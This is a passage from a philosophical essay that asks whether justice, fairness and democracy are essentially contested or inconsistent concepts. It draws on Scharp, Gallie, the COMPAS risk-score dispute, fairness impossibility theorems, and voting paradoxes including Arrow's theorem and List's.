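People who have noticed the conflict can give misleading answers, because they may be describing a concept they have repaired. Asking someone who has never met a case in which work and need conflict would be more informative.

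The test must also cover the rules people use for weighing reasons. Suppose everyone who understood "just" took it for granted that no amount of work can outweigh a need, and also that a year's work outweighs a thirsty person's need for one cup of tea. Work and need would each be pro tanto considerations, but the two rules for weighing them would contradict each other.

### Rejecting a principle without changing the subject

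Whether a principle is constitutive depends, by Scharp's criterion, on how listeners would react if someone rejected it. Pinder gives the example of a speaker who says that French red wines tend to be hoppy. One listener might wonder what the speaker means by "hoppy", Anya might wonder what the speaker means by "wine", and Catalina might not wonder about the meaning of any word. The principle that French red wines do not tend to be hoppy is then constitutive of "hoppy" for the first listener, of "wine" for Anya and of no word for Catalina.

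The ordinary principles about truth do well on this test, and Scharp adds that we need them to use the word "true" in the usual way. We use it to endorse claims without repeating them, as in "Everything the witness said is true". That remark would be useless if we couldn't conclude from it that things were as the witness described.

The test gives a different result for Ana and Ben. Each rejects the other's criterion, but neither asks what the other means by "just". Each thinks the other is wrong about justice, rather than talking about something else. The word also still serves its purpose, since they can use it to argue about who should get the coins.

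This suggests an argument against Scharp from his own criterion:

1. If a principle is constitutive of justice for Ana, then someone's rejecting it gives her a reason to suspect that he means something else by "just".
2. Ben rejects the strict contribution rule, and Ana has no such suspicion.
3. The strict contribution rule is therefore probably not constitutive of justice for Ana. The same reasoning applies to Ben and the strict need rule.
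4. If neither rule is constitutive, the conflict between them does not make the concept inconsistent.

Scharp can reply that the reason for suspicion is only pro tanto, so other evidence can outweigh it. Ana knows that Ben learned the word the same way she did, agrees with her about most cases and wants to settle the same question. She may have some reason to think he means something else but much better reason to think he doesn't. Scharp mentions the philosopher Timothy Williamson's example of a man who denies that every vixen is a vixen. He thinks the sentence implies that vixens exist, and a conspiracy theory has convinced him that there are none. Once he explains this, we can accept that he means what everyone else means by "vixen", although he has rejected about as good a candidate for a constitutive principle as there could be.

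This reply shows that people can share a concept while disagreeing about its constitutive principles, so premise 2 needs more than Ana's final judgement that she and Ben mean the same thing. But Scharp also says that someone who denies a constitutive principle has to convince the others that she means the same as they do and that she has a good reason for departing from the norm. Williamson's man has to do this, but Ben doesn't, because Ana will start arguing with him as soon as he says "Hours aren't everything". She seems to have no suspicion that he means something different, so there is nothing for the other evidence to outweigh.

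Scharp could answer that the suspicion has faded because everyone has heard people argue about work and need. Something similar has happened among philosophers of truth. If a logician rejects one of the principles behind the liar paradox, her colleagues will treat her as offering a theory of truth. If the argument above worked for justice, it might seem to show that the principle she rejects is not constitutive of truth either.

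But the two cases differ. Logicians reject the principle because of a famous paradox, and usually only for sentences like L. If one of them denied it for "Snow is white", even her colleagues would wonder what she meant. Ben rejects the contribution rule in an ordinary case about wages, and his rejection makes sense without a paradox. We could also study people who have not heard the argument before, such as children who are told for the first time that a hungry sibling should get a larger share. If they argue about hunger and chores and do not ask what "fair" means, then there was never any suspicion to wear off.

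This creates a general difficulty for Scharp's explanation of long disputes. The more openly and easily people reject a principle, the less likely it is to be constitutive by his criterion. But he explains these disputes as clashes between constitutive principles, so he needs the disputed principles to be constitutive. He can meet this difficulty for truth, because ordinary speakers hardly ever reject the principles that cause the trouble. It is much harder to meet for justice, because people without philosophical training reject one another's criteria every day. Gallie expects them to, because he holds that the rival uses of a contested concept together make up its "standard general use", so rejecting a rival's criterion is part of using the concept normally.

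The argument counts only against the view that the criteria Ana and Ben openly dispute make the concept of justice inconsistent. Justice could still be inconsistent, because more abstract principles that they both take for granted and never discuss could conflict.

The test can go wrong in both directions. Pinder imagines denying one of Scharp's axioms for ascending and descending truth during an intense debate. Scharp might suspect a logical mistake, or that Pinder had forgotten the axiom, without wondering what the words meant. Pinder therefore thinks people can also follow a principle because they explicitly intend to, whether or not its denial would make them question anyone's meaning.

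People may also fail to suspect a real difference in meaning. Those arguing about whether the man goes round the squirrel did not realise they were using "going round" in two senses. So Ana's lack of suspicion does not prove that she and Ben share a concept. Her reaction matters here because Scharp defines constitutive principles by such reactions. Eklund, who defines them by what competent speakers are disposed to accept, could give it less weight.

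Finally, as Pinder points out, Scharp does not say how strong a listener's reaction must be for a principle to count as constitutive. Scharp wrote in 2018 that researchers were testing his theory's predictions. Studies of the word "just" would be more useful than further intuitions about Ana and Ben, provided they recorded listeners' first reactions as well as their final judgements.

### Gallie's last two conditions

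Condition VI is that the parties share an exemplar. Ana and Ben have no obvious one, and neither do people who disagree about the liar sentence, so the condition does not separate the two cases. An exemplar could even be the source of an inconsistency. If the co-operative's founders had passed down two strict rules, one for hourly pay and one for equal support, their heirs could share an exemplar and inherit a contradiction from it.

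It can also be hard to tell whether people share an exemplar. Evnine notes that some people who call themselves Christians may rely on gospels that others exclude from the Bible, so the parties may disagree about what the exemplar contains. He also describes a Nietzschean critic who despises early Christianity but still has a view about which modern group is its heir. That critic uses the word competently without accepting the exemplar's authority.

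According to van der Burg, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks a contested concept can be unified by a common problem to which people give different answers. This account fits Ana and Ben better, since both are trying to work out how to divide what people have earned together. But logicians who study the liar paradox also share a problem, so a shared problem cannot show that a concept is contested rather than inconsistent.

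Condition VII is also an awkward test because it concerns whether people are justified in continuing to use the concept against one another, rather than what the concept is like. Evnine finds Gallie confused on this point. In the 1964 version of his paper, Gallie says that the first five conditions sufficiently explain what it means for a concept to be essentially contested. He then says that they do not distinguish such a concept from a radically confused one, and that the two further conditions that do so concern whether its use is justified. Evnine concludes that Gallie never states a consistent position on what an essentially contested concept is.

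We can see the problem by changing what happens after the argument about the coins. In one version, Ana and Ben become more careful about recording hours and set up a fund for sick workers. In another, they stop speaking and the co-operative collapses. The first outcome supports condition VII and the second counts against it, although Ana and Ben have the same concept of justice and the same reasons in both versions.

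An inconsistent concept could also satisfy the spirit of condition VII. Competition between solutions to the liar paradox has produced new systems of logic, a much better understanding of truth, and Scharp's own replacement concepts. If Scharp is right, this competition was productive even though the concept of truth is inconsistent.

Van der Burg avoids the problem by dropping condition VI and treating condition VII as a possible benefit of debate, not a requirement. He bases his account on the first four conditions, which concern the concept's meaning. He also distinguishes *contestable* concepts, which meet those four, from *contested* ones, which people are arguing about. This classification is clearer, but it gives up the two conditions Gallie introduced to rule out confusion. Van der Burg relies instead on the idea that all the parties are interpreting one ideal, such as democracy or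 privacy, whose meaning nobody can state completely. A defender of the inconsistency account could reply that this is because the concept's principles conflict.

### Concepts that are both contested and inconsistent

Neither account rules out a concept that is both contested and inconsistent. Gallie used Immanuel Kant's Antinomies as his example when he introduced the idea of explaining why a term must stay in dispute. In the Antinomies, Kant set out apparent proofs on both sides of questions such as whether the world had a beginning in time. A conflict within human reasoning is supposed to explain why these disputes continue.

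A concept can be both contested and inconsistent. Suppose a co-operative honours some people as "model members", and everyone learns two strict rules with the phrase: anyone who has kept every promise to the co-operative is a model member, and nobody who has left a fellow member in danger is one. If someone denied either rule, the others would wonder what she meant by the phrase.

Finn has kept every promise he ever made to the co-operative. One morning, while hurrying to open the shop at eight as he had promised, he walked past a member lying injured in the road. Finn is a model member by the first rule but not by the second, so the concept is inconsistent.

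Neither rule covers Greta and Hugo, who have each broken a promise but never left anyone in danger. Greta works harder than anyone else, while Hugo is always the first to help. The members argue over which of them better deserves the honour. Greta's admirers cite how hard the founders worked, and Hugo's cite how kind they were. New circumstances keep bringing out different merits in each of them, and the rivalry encourages everyone to work harder and help more. This argument fits Gallie's account well.

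The members could repair the concept by limiting the first rule to people who have never left anyone in danger. Finn would no longer count as a model member, and the contradiction would disappear, but the argument about Greta and Hugo would continue unchanged. Someone who wants to repair a concept should therefore find out which of its disputes the inconsistency causes.

In other cases, an inconsistency may start a contest. Scharp describes how the philosopher David Lewis handled conflicting platitudes about a philosophical term by looking for whatever comes closest to satisfying a weighted majority of them. If people weight the platitudes differently, they will argue over an inconsistent concept much as the supporters in Gallie's example argue over speed and direction.

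A contest can also expose a problem in a neighbouring concept. Gallie observed that we usually think a person's duty involves what any other rational being would do in a similar situation. But many duties depend on which use of "social justice" a person accepts. If Ana and Ben each had to pay out the coins, Ana would think it her duty to divide them 80–20, and Ben would think it his to divide them 50–50. We could say that their situations differ because their views of justice differ, but Gallie thought this would make this requirement on duty trivial. He also thought that if their views do not count as part of the situation, the requirement cannot be applied to many very important issues.

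Gallie left this question to moral philosophers and did not claim that the concept of duty was inconsistent. Suppose someone insisted that the requirement applies here, that the two situations are the same, and that Ana and Ben each have the duty they think they have. These claims can't all be true, but they would make the concept of duty inconsistent only if all of them were constitutive of it. People could easily reject the last claim by saying that Ana or Ben is mistaken about their duty.

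### When the diagnosis is itself in dispute

Van der Burg calls a concept second-order essentially contested if some people reasonably regard it as essentially contested and others reasonably deny this. His main example is law. Legal positivists such as H. L. A. Hart think we can describe what law is in neutral terms. Their opponents, such as Ronald Dworkin, think we can understand law only in light of values such as legality. Van der Burg reserves the term "essentially contested" for concepts tied to ideals, so law is not essentially contested if the positivists are right.

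Van der Burg thinks that justice, like fairness, is essentially contested but not second-order essentially contested, because nobody can reasonably deny that it refers to an ideal. He grants that someone could define justice in purely descriptive terms, as "giving everyone exactly the same", but most people would say that this misses much of what the word means.

Van der Burg's reason for treating the matter as settled is a good reply to someone who thinks justice is value-neutral, but it does not answer Scharp. He can agree that justice is an ideal and still maintain that its principles conflict.

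Whether justice counts as essentially contested also depends on which of Gallie's conditions we use. Ana and Ben's concept probably does not qualify if a shared exemplar is necessary, but it clearly does if we follow van der Burg and drop that condition. The phrase "essentially contested concept" has itself come to resemble one of Gallie's examples, since writers rank his seven conditions differently and many claim to be developing the idea in his original paper. The resemblance is incomplete, because calling a concept essentially contested does not credit it with an achievement.

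Van der Burg adds that contestability comes in degrees. He thinks justice is more contestable than freedom of religion because it is more complex. The secrecy of elections is only marginally contestable, because most legal systems define it precisely and its link to the ideal of democracy is indirect. There may be no sharp line between a contested concept and an ordinary one.

People can still give reasons for or against either diagnosis. The dispute about law is hard to end because the parties disagree about whether ideals belong in the description of law. The claim that the concept of justice is inconsistent is easier to examine. Someone who believes it can state the principles, derive the contradiction and show that people who deny those principles seem to be changing the subject. Ana and Ben could check each step without first agreeing about what justice requires.

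## Fairness in risk scores: criteria that cannot all be met

The attempts to derive a contradiction from justice needed premises that people can easily reject. Fairness looks like a better candidate for an inconsistent concept, because researchers have proved that several plausible criteria for a fair risk score conflict with one another. A risk score estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as commit another crime or default on a loan.

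### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial risk score that courts across the United States have used in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole. It rates defendants from 1 to 10, using a questionnaire on topics including past arrests, employment and drug use. The questionnaire has no question about race.

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records for the two years after they were scored. It treated any score above 4 as a flag for higher risk, and counted people as reoffending if the police arrested them for a new crime. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, COMPAS flagged 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 23% of the white ones. It gave low scores to 48% of the white defendants who did reoffend and 28% of the black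 ones. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against black defendants.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups. In ProPublica's own data, 63% of flagged black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants went on to reoffend. ProPublica accepted in its response that the figure was about 60% for both groups, but stood by its finding about the mistakes.

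*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies an error in how ProPublica assembled its data that raised the overall reoffending rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes how reliable the flags appear, but has little effect on the rates of mistakes that ProPublica complained about. So the dispute did not depend on that error, since ProPublica and Northpointe were applying different criteria of fairness to the same score.

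### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose a score flags people in two groups of 100. In group A, 50 people reoffend, and in group B, 20 do. In both groups, the score flags 80% of those who reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend, with a flag | 40 | 16 |
| Reoffend, no flag | 10 | 4 |
| Do not reoffend, with a flag | 10 | 4 |
| Do not reoffend, no flag | 40 | 76 |
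| Predictive value: share of those with a flag who reoffend | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate: share of those who reoffend and have no flag | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate: share of those who do not reoffend but have a flag | 20% | 5% |

The false negative rate is a share of the people who reoffend, and the false positive rate is a share of those who do not. A person in group A who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged as someone in group B who will not reoffend. ProPublica found this kind of difference. It arises here because the groups have different base rates, or proportions of people who reoffend.

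We could make the false positive rates equal by flagging more people in group B. If the score wrongly flagged 16 of the 80 who do not reoffend, the rate would be 20% in both groups. But then only 16 of the 32 people flagged in group B would reoffend, so a flag would be right 50% of the time in group B, compared with 80% in group A.

Or we could flag fewer people in group A. To lower that group's false positive rate to 5% while keeping the predictive value at 80%, the score would have to flag only 10 of the 50 who reoffend, and an average of 2.5 of those who don't. It would then miss 80% of the people who reoffend in group A but only 20% in group B.

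Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these quantities are always related in the same way. If p is a group's base rate, PPV the predictive value, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate, then:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A, this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, and for group B, 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. If two groups have different base rates but the same predictive value, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal, provided that some flags are right and some are wrong. This condition is needed because a score that flagged 40 people in group A and 16 in group B, all of whom reoffended, would meet all three criteria even if it missed some people. COMPAS produces both false positives and false negatives, and Chouldechova found base rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants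 in ProPublica's data. So if COMPAS had met Northpointe's criterion exactly, it would have failed at least part of ProPublica's.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.7, 70% reoffend.
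- Balance for the positive class: the people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: the people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A score can satisfy all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. In both group A and group B, let x be the average score of those who reoffend and y the average score of those who don't. Calibration requires the scores in each group to add up to the number of people in it who reoffend. So in group A, 50x + 50y = 50, which means x + y = 1. In group B, 20x + 80y = 20, which means x + 4y = 1. Both equations hold only if y is 0 and x is 1, so the score would have to give 1 to everyone who reoffends and 0 to everyone else.

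The proof does not assume that a computer produces the score, so it also applies to a judge who estimates probabilities. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come very close to satisfying all three conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports research in which many models approximately met several conflicting fairness criteria once the researchers allowed small gaps between groups. Tests on 18 real datasets suggested that the trade-offs are often smaller in practice than the theorems imply. If a gap of a few percentage points is tolerable, a conflict between exact criteria may not matter much, but the gap in false positive rates for COMPAS was 22 points.

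Later results limit other ways of resolving the conflict. Adding criteria will not help, because according to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), a score can pass any finite checklist and still treat the groups differently in ways the checklist does not cover. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people who change their behaviour in response to how an algorithm classifies them. The criteria can then all be met, but only if people with the same classification receive different rewards or penalties depending on their group, which many would also consider unfair.

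### A contradiction in fairness

Someone could take the theorems to show that the concept of fairness is inconsistent. *Embracing Contradiction* comes close to this when it treats the conflicting criteria as all derived from a single concept of algorithmic fairness. Scharp's definition covers conflicts with established facts, and unequal base rates are often a fact. The argument would need three premises:

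1. A score is fair only if its predictive value is the same for both groups.
2. A score is fair only if its false positive and false negative rates are the same for both groups.
3. Some score whose flags are sometimes right and sometimes wrong is fair to groups with different base rates.

As with Ana and Ben's coins, the first two premises are consistent with each other. They imply only that no such score is fair. This is a problem for courts, but some scholars have accepted conclusions of this kind. Kleinberg and colleagues wrote that, outside special cases, any assignment of scores is open to "natural criticisms on the grounds of bias". People also understand the claim that no risk score is unbiased, even if they disagree with it, so it is doubtful that the third premise is part of the concept.

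Still, there is a stronger case for calling fairness inconsistent than there was for justice. Ana and Ben each accepted a different strict rule, but one person could easily accept all the criteria for a fair score before learning of the theorems. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that their three conditions all seem to express the same requirement, that a score should work equally well whichever group a person belongs to.

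### Rival conceptions of fairness

On another reading, the criteria belong to rival conceptions of fairness. A defendant in group B who will not reoffend would want to know how likely the score is to flag people like him by mistake. It wrongly flags 4 of the 80 people in group B who don't reoffend, or 5%. A judge deciding whether to release people sees only the flags, and would want to know how often they are wrong. Group B has 20 flags, so the same 4 mistakes are 20% of them. Either person could reasonably think that fairness requires their own figure to be the same for both groups.

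This fits Gallie's idea of a complex achievement whose parts people rank differently. The dispute is also more than verbal, because researchers already have separate terms for predictive value and false positive rates, and people who use them correctly can still disagree about which kind of score a court should use.

The best criterion may depend on what the score is for. Loi and Heitz (2022) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that miscalibration is unfair in some cases but not in others, so an example in which it seems unfair cannot establish a general rule. An example from the philosopher Clinton Castro supports a similar point about false positives. Suppose a score flags defendants at high risk of committing a violent crime, and those flagged receive vouchers for free anger management counselling. Because more men than women commit such crimes, men have a higher false positive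 rate. It would be odd for a peaceful man to complain that he was more likely than a peaceful woman to be offered free counselling, but he would have a much better complaint if being flagged sent him to jail.

Skirpan and Gorelick (2017) argue in *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning* that what is fair depends on the community and the context, so an engineer who picks a criterion is claiming an authority that may not be legitimate. On their view, a system can be fair only if its makers justify their choice of criterion for that context and give the people it affects a way to object.

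People may also disagree about what fairness is, not just about which statistic to equalise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, some theorists think we can judge fairness only by comparing how an algorithm assesses different people or groups. Others think an algorithm can be unfair simply because it is inaccurate or obscure. These theorists could regard a score as unfair even if it met every criterion in the theorems.

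### Coins and rooms

A third possibility is that some of the criteria are not requirements of fairness. In *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), Long criticises talk of a trade-off between calibration and equal false positive rates for assuming that both matter morally. The levelling-down objection gives a reason to doubt that equal false positive rates do. In the example above, we could equalise the rates by wrongly flagging 12 more people in group B, but this would make nobody in group A better off.

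Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, offers a more general argument. He imagines a case in which people receive coins at random and then go at random into room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses that number as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. The algorithm does not seem to treat anyone unfairly on the basis of their room, since it ignores rooms and no other method could be expected to predict better.

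Suppose room A has twelve people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has ten with coins labelled 0.6 and ten with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as the labels suggest, ten people in each room get heads. In room A, the algorithm predicts heads for twelve people and is right about nine. In room B, it predicts heads for ten and is right about six. The results differ by almost every measure:

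| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |

The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have biases closer to 0.5, which makes them harder to predict. Hedden goes through eleven criteria from the literature and shows that the algorithm violates all except calibration within groups. He considers the algorithm perfectly fair, so he concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness and that violating them does not count even slightly against an algorithm.

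Because the base rates are equal, giving everyone a score of 0.5 satisfies all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions. But that score uses none of the information on the labels, and it is hard to believe that fairness requires anyone to use it.

If Hedden is right, at most one of the conflicting criteria is a requirement of fairness, so the theorems do not show a conflict within fairness. He does not argue that COMPAS is fair, and he accepts that violating one of the other criteria might be evidence that an algorithm is unfair in some other way, such as by relying on a stand-in for race. He also distinguishes a fair prediction from a fair use of it. If a fair score harms a disadvantaged group, it may be better to change how courts use the score, or the conditions people live in, than to change the score.

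### Are people like coins?

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply that the example is unlike most machine learning. We can find out how often a coin lands heads by tossing it many times, but we can't release a defendant many times to see how often he reoffends. We have to predict his behaviour from other people's. Viganò and colleagues think this raises a moral problem because people have a right to be treated as individuals, though other considerations can outweigh it. Such predictions may therefore have to meet extra conditions to be fair, possibly including equal error rates. In a summary of the paper, Hertweck (2023) accepts Hedden's argument but denies that it applies to most systems in use.

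Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, thinks the example is easy to adapt. Suppose the coins come from factory runs, every coin in a run has the same bias, and the labels are based on how earlier coins from that run landed. Suppose the system also uses the predictions to distribute scarce goods by lottery. The system now infers something about one person's coin from other coins, and it still seems fair. Viganò and colleagues could answer that data about other coins are still not data about other people.

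A version in Hedden's paper avoids this answer. In it, people scored by any perfectly calibrated algorithm that predicts reoffending are assigned at random to two rooms. The algorithm's error rates may differ between the rooms, but that would not mean it treats anyone unfairly because of their room, even if it learned from other people's records.

The best remaining reply is that the groups in the example are rooms, which, as Hedden acknowledges, have no history of oppression and do not influence how people behave. Someone could maintain that error rates must be equal only between groups such as races, and neither version of the example refutes that. But they would need to explain why a group's history makes unequal error rates unfair in themselves, rather than just a warning that something else is wrong.

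### Does calibration survive?

Hedden tentatively keeps calibration because a score that violated it would have different evidential value for different groups. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, replies that this reasoning overlooks how many groups each person belongs to. In one of Hu's examples, Emily, a white 20-year-old woman, has a risk score of 8. The score is calibrated by race and by age, and 80% of white people with an 8 have the outcome it predicts, as do 80% of 20-year-olds with an 8. But the figure is 67.5% for women with an 8 and 70% for white 20-year-old women with an 8. Because Emily belongs to all these groups, calibration by race doesn't tell us what her 8 means.

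Only a perfect score could be calibrated for every group, since we can always define a group made up of the people a score gets wrong. Hu concludes that calibration can't guarantee that equal scores mean the same thing for different individuals. This removes the main reason for preferring calibration to the other criteria, though Hu allows that there may be another reason.

Fleisher goes further and argues that calibration is not necessary for fairness. In Fleisher's example, a city wants to remove lead paint, which is more common in the homes of black residents. Missing a house could poison a child, while treating one costs little, so the city's system gives every house the maximum score of 10. A 10 is then more likely to be correct for a black homeowner than for a white one, which violates calibration, but nobody has grounds for complaint. Hedden could reply that the example shows only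 that treating every house is a fair decision. A system that gives every house a 10 hardly predicts anything, and Hedden's question was about predictions.

A case of affirmative action is harder to dismiss in this way, because the scores distinguish between people. Suppose a college deliberately gives black applicants somewhat higher scores than their chances of graduating would justify, to make up for past injustice. Fleisher thinks this can be fair. Many people disagree, so the case will not persuade everyone that calibration is unnecessary for fairness, but it shows that people can argue about this without suspecting one another of misusing the word "fairness".

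### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show that the criteria conflict whenever the theorems' conditions hold. An argument that the concept of fairness is inconsistent would also have to show that the criteria are constitutive of it. By Scharp's test, they do not seem to be constitutive. Northpointe rejected equal error rates as a test of bias, and ProPublica argued with the company without asking what it meant by "biased". Hedden rejects ten criteria, and his critics do not accuse him of changing the subject. Chouldechova, who proved one of the theorems, describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

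The more general principle that a score should not treat people worse because of their group does better on this test, since someone who denied it would seem to be using "fair" very strangely. But the theorems do not apply to this principle until someone specifies what counts as worse treatment, which is what ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about.

Evidence about how ordinary people judge fairness could change this verdict. If some people chose equal predictive value and others chose equal error rates, that would suggest rival conceptions. Support for the inconsistency account would require evidence that the same people, when asked about each criterion separately, endorse all of them and are puzzled when anyone rejects one. They should be asked before they see the figures for groups A and B, because people who have seen the conflict may already be repairing the concept.

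Fleisher proposes another way to keep all the criteria, by treating them as evidence of fairness rather than as parts of it. For example, Lisa's coat on the rack is evidence that she is in the office. If a reliable colleague says she is out, the evidence conflicts, but that doesn't make the concept of being in the office inconsistent. Similarly, calibration may be some evidence that COMPAS is fair, while its unequal false positive rates are stronger evidence that it is not, because a false positive can keep someone in jail who would not have reoffended. On this account, fairness could be a single, consistent concept that no statistic defines.

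The account depends on some view of what fairness requires, because people need one to say which statistic is better evidence in a particular case. Fleisher intends the account to work with several existing theories, including one on which treatment is fair if nobody could reasonably reject the principle behind it. People who hold different theories may weigh the same evidence differently, so they would continue to contest what fairness requires.

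It is harder to say whether the contest does any good, as Gallie's last condition requires. It has produced precise criteria for fairness and proofs about how they relate. But Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear connection with what happens to people, which depends on the organisations that use it. If so, the research could advance without making courts any fairer.

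The conflict between the criteria also depends on facts that people may be able to change. Fleisher attributes the different rearrest rates in Broward County to injustice, probably in both economic opportunities and policing, and expects a fair score in a just society to satisfy both calibration and equal false positive rates. Equal base rates would remove the obstacle that the theorems identify, but they would not guarantee that a score meets both criteria, because the two rooms in Hedden's example have equal base rates and unequal error rates. Hedden adds, however, that real groups with equal base rates, unlike his two rooms, would probably also have similar spreads of risk.

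## Democracy: voting paradoxes and the proposal to abandon the word

Theorems about democracy, like those about fairness, show that plausible requirements conflict. These requirements concern how a group turns its members' preferences into a single decision, and some political scientists have concluded from the theorems that one of the main ideas behind democracy fails. Cappelen argues against the word "democracy" because he thinks it probably has no meaning, and his argument does not depend on these theorems.

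### A majority cycle

Suppose Barton, the town that decides most things at open meetings, can afford an arts centre, a bridge or a clinic. Only three people come to the meeting.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | Arts centre | Bridge | Clinic |
| Jon | Bridge | Clinic | Arts centre |
| Kim | Clinic | Arts centre | Bridge |

Ida and Kim prefer the arts centre to the bridge. Ida and Jon prefer the bridge to the clinic. Jon and Kim prefer the clinic to the arts centre. Each person has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whatever Barton builds, two of the three would have preferred the same alternative. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century.

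Suppose the meeting votes on two projects and then puts the winner against the third. If everyone votes honestly, the project left out of the first vote wins, so the chair can get any result by choosing the order. Voters can also gain by voting against their real preferences. If the first vote is between the arts centre and the bridge, Ida's honest vote leads to the clinic, her last choice. If she votes for the bridge instead, she gets the bridge, her second choice.

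Three people can rank three projects in 216 combinations, and 12 of these produce a cycle. If every combination were equally likely, a cycle would occur 5.6% of the time. But people's preferences usually have some pattern. For example, if people were choosing between a small, a medium and a large budget, and nobody ranked the medium one last, a cycle would be impossible.

### What Arrow's theorem adds

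Barton might hope to avoid cycles by using a better rule than majority voting. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that every rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options violates at least one of these requirements:

- The rule produces a complete and consistent group ranking, whatever rankings the voters have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranks it higher.
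- How the group ranks two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- There is no voter whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

Majority voting violates the first requirement, as the cycle shows. A points system avoids cycles but violates the third. Suppose five people give two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three of them rank the arts centre first, the bridge second and the clinic third, while the other two rank the bridge first, the clinic second and the arts centre third. The bridge gets 7 points, the arts centre 6 and the clinic 2. If the clinic then proves too expensive and they vote again on the other two projects, the arts centre wins by three votes to two, although nobody has changed their mind about either project.

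Majority voting satisfies all four requirements when there are only two options, so the theorem does not imply that every vote goes wrong. The theorem also covers only rules based on rankings, which leave out how strongly people prefer one option to another.

### Is there a popular will?

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker drew a much broader conclusion from such results, that the populist idea of a popular will fails. He used "populism" for the view that voting reveals the will of the people, which the government should then carry out. He objected that reasonable voting rules can produce different winners from the same preferences. The five voters in Barton would choose the arts centre by majority vote and the bridge by points, and their preferences do not show which rule is right. He also argued that because some people control the agenda and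 others vote strategically, we often can't tell whether a result reflects what voters want.

Riker still defended democracy on what he called the liberal view, which requires only that elections allow voters to remove officials.

Gerry Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003) challenges Riker's evidence that cycles have affected real politics. One of Riker's examples was a bill before the United States House of Representatives in 1846 to fund a peace settlement with Mexico. An amendment, the Wilmot Proviso, would have banned slavery in any territory the country gained. Riker thought majority preferences formed a cycle among the bill with the ban, the bill without it and no bill. But congressmen do not record their full rankings when they vote, so Riker had to infer them. Mackie re-examined this and Riker's other cases, and argued that nearly all the supposed cycles disappear once we infer people's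 preferences more carefully. He also argued that reasonable voting rules usually produce the same result given the kinds of preferences people have in practice.

This is a good reply to the claim that election results are generally meaningless, but it does not refute Arrow's theorem, which does not depend on how common cycles are. Riker's own view also has a problem. If votes are arbitrary, a vote to remove an official is arbitrary too. Riker could answer that even an unreliable threat of removal restrains officials. But the threat gives them a reason to please voters only if pleasing voters makes removal less likely, in which case the votes are not entirely arbitrary.

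### List's three requirements

Christian List presents the conflict as a choice between conceptions of democracy in *The Logical Space of Democracy* (2011). He considers three requirements for a democratic procedure:

- Robustness to pluralism: it works whatever combination of views people hold.
- Basic majoritarianism: the group accepts a claim only if a majority of its members do.
- Collective rationality: the group's views are consistent and settle every question before it.

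List shows that, except in the simplest decisions, no procedure can satisfy all three requirements. In Barton, majorities rank the arts centre above the bridge, the bridge above the clinic, and the clinic above the arts centre. If the town settles all three comparisons by majority, its views are inconsistent.

Barton can give up any one of the requirements. It could give up pluralism by relying on discussion to bring people's views closer before they vote. It could give up majoritarianism by letting a committee decide, even if the committee overrules the majority on some question. Or it could give up collective rationality by accepting only what all three people agree on, which would leave every question unsettled. List thinks people will choose differently because they disagree about what matters most in a democracy, so rival conceptions of democracy can be sorted by which requirement they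 give up.

### One conception or the whole concept?

List's result leads to a contradiction only if we also assume that some procedure for complex decisions is democratic and that anything democratic must satisfy all three requirements. By Scharp's test, the requirements do not seem to be constitutive of democracy. Ashby's elected council can adopt a policy that most residents oppose, and people who still call the town democratic do not seem to misunderstand the word. Someone who complains that a democratic parliament has made inconsistent decisions does not seem to misunderstand it either.

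Riker's argument also challenges only one conception of democracy, not the concept itself, since he rejected the idea of a popular will but continued to defend democracy. Of Gallie's three descriptions of democracy, the power to remove governments depends most directly on counting votes, and Riker kept that one. The other two, an equal chance of reaching office and active participation in politics, do not require a popular will either.

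List's result helps explain why a contest over democracy might last. On Gallie's account, people rank the parts of a complex achievement differently, but new institutions might in principle give everyone more of what they want. If List is right, no procedure could fully satisfy people who each insist on a different one of his requirements. They would still have something to argue about even if they agreed on all the facts and fully understood each other.

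### Gallie's conditions in political science

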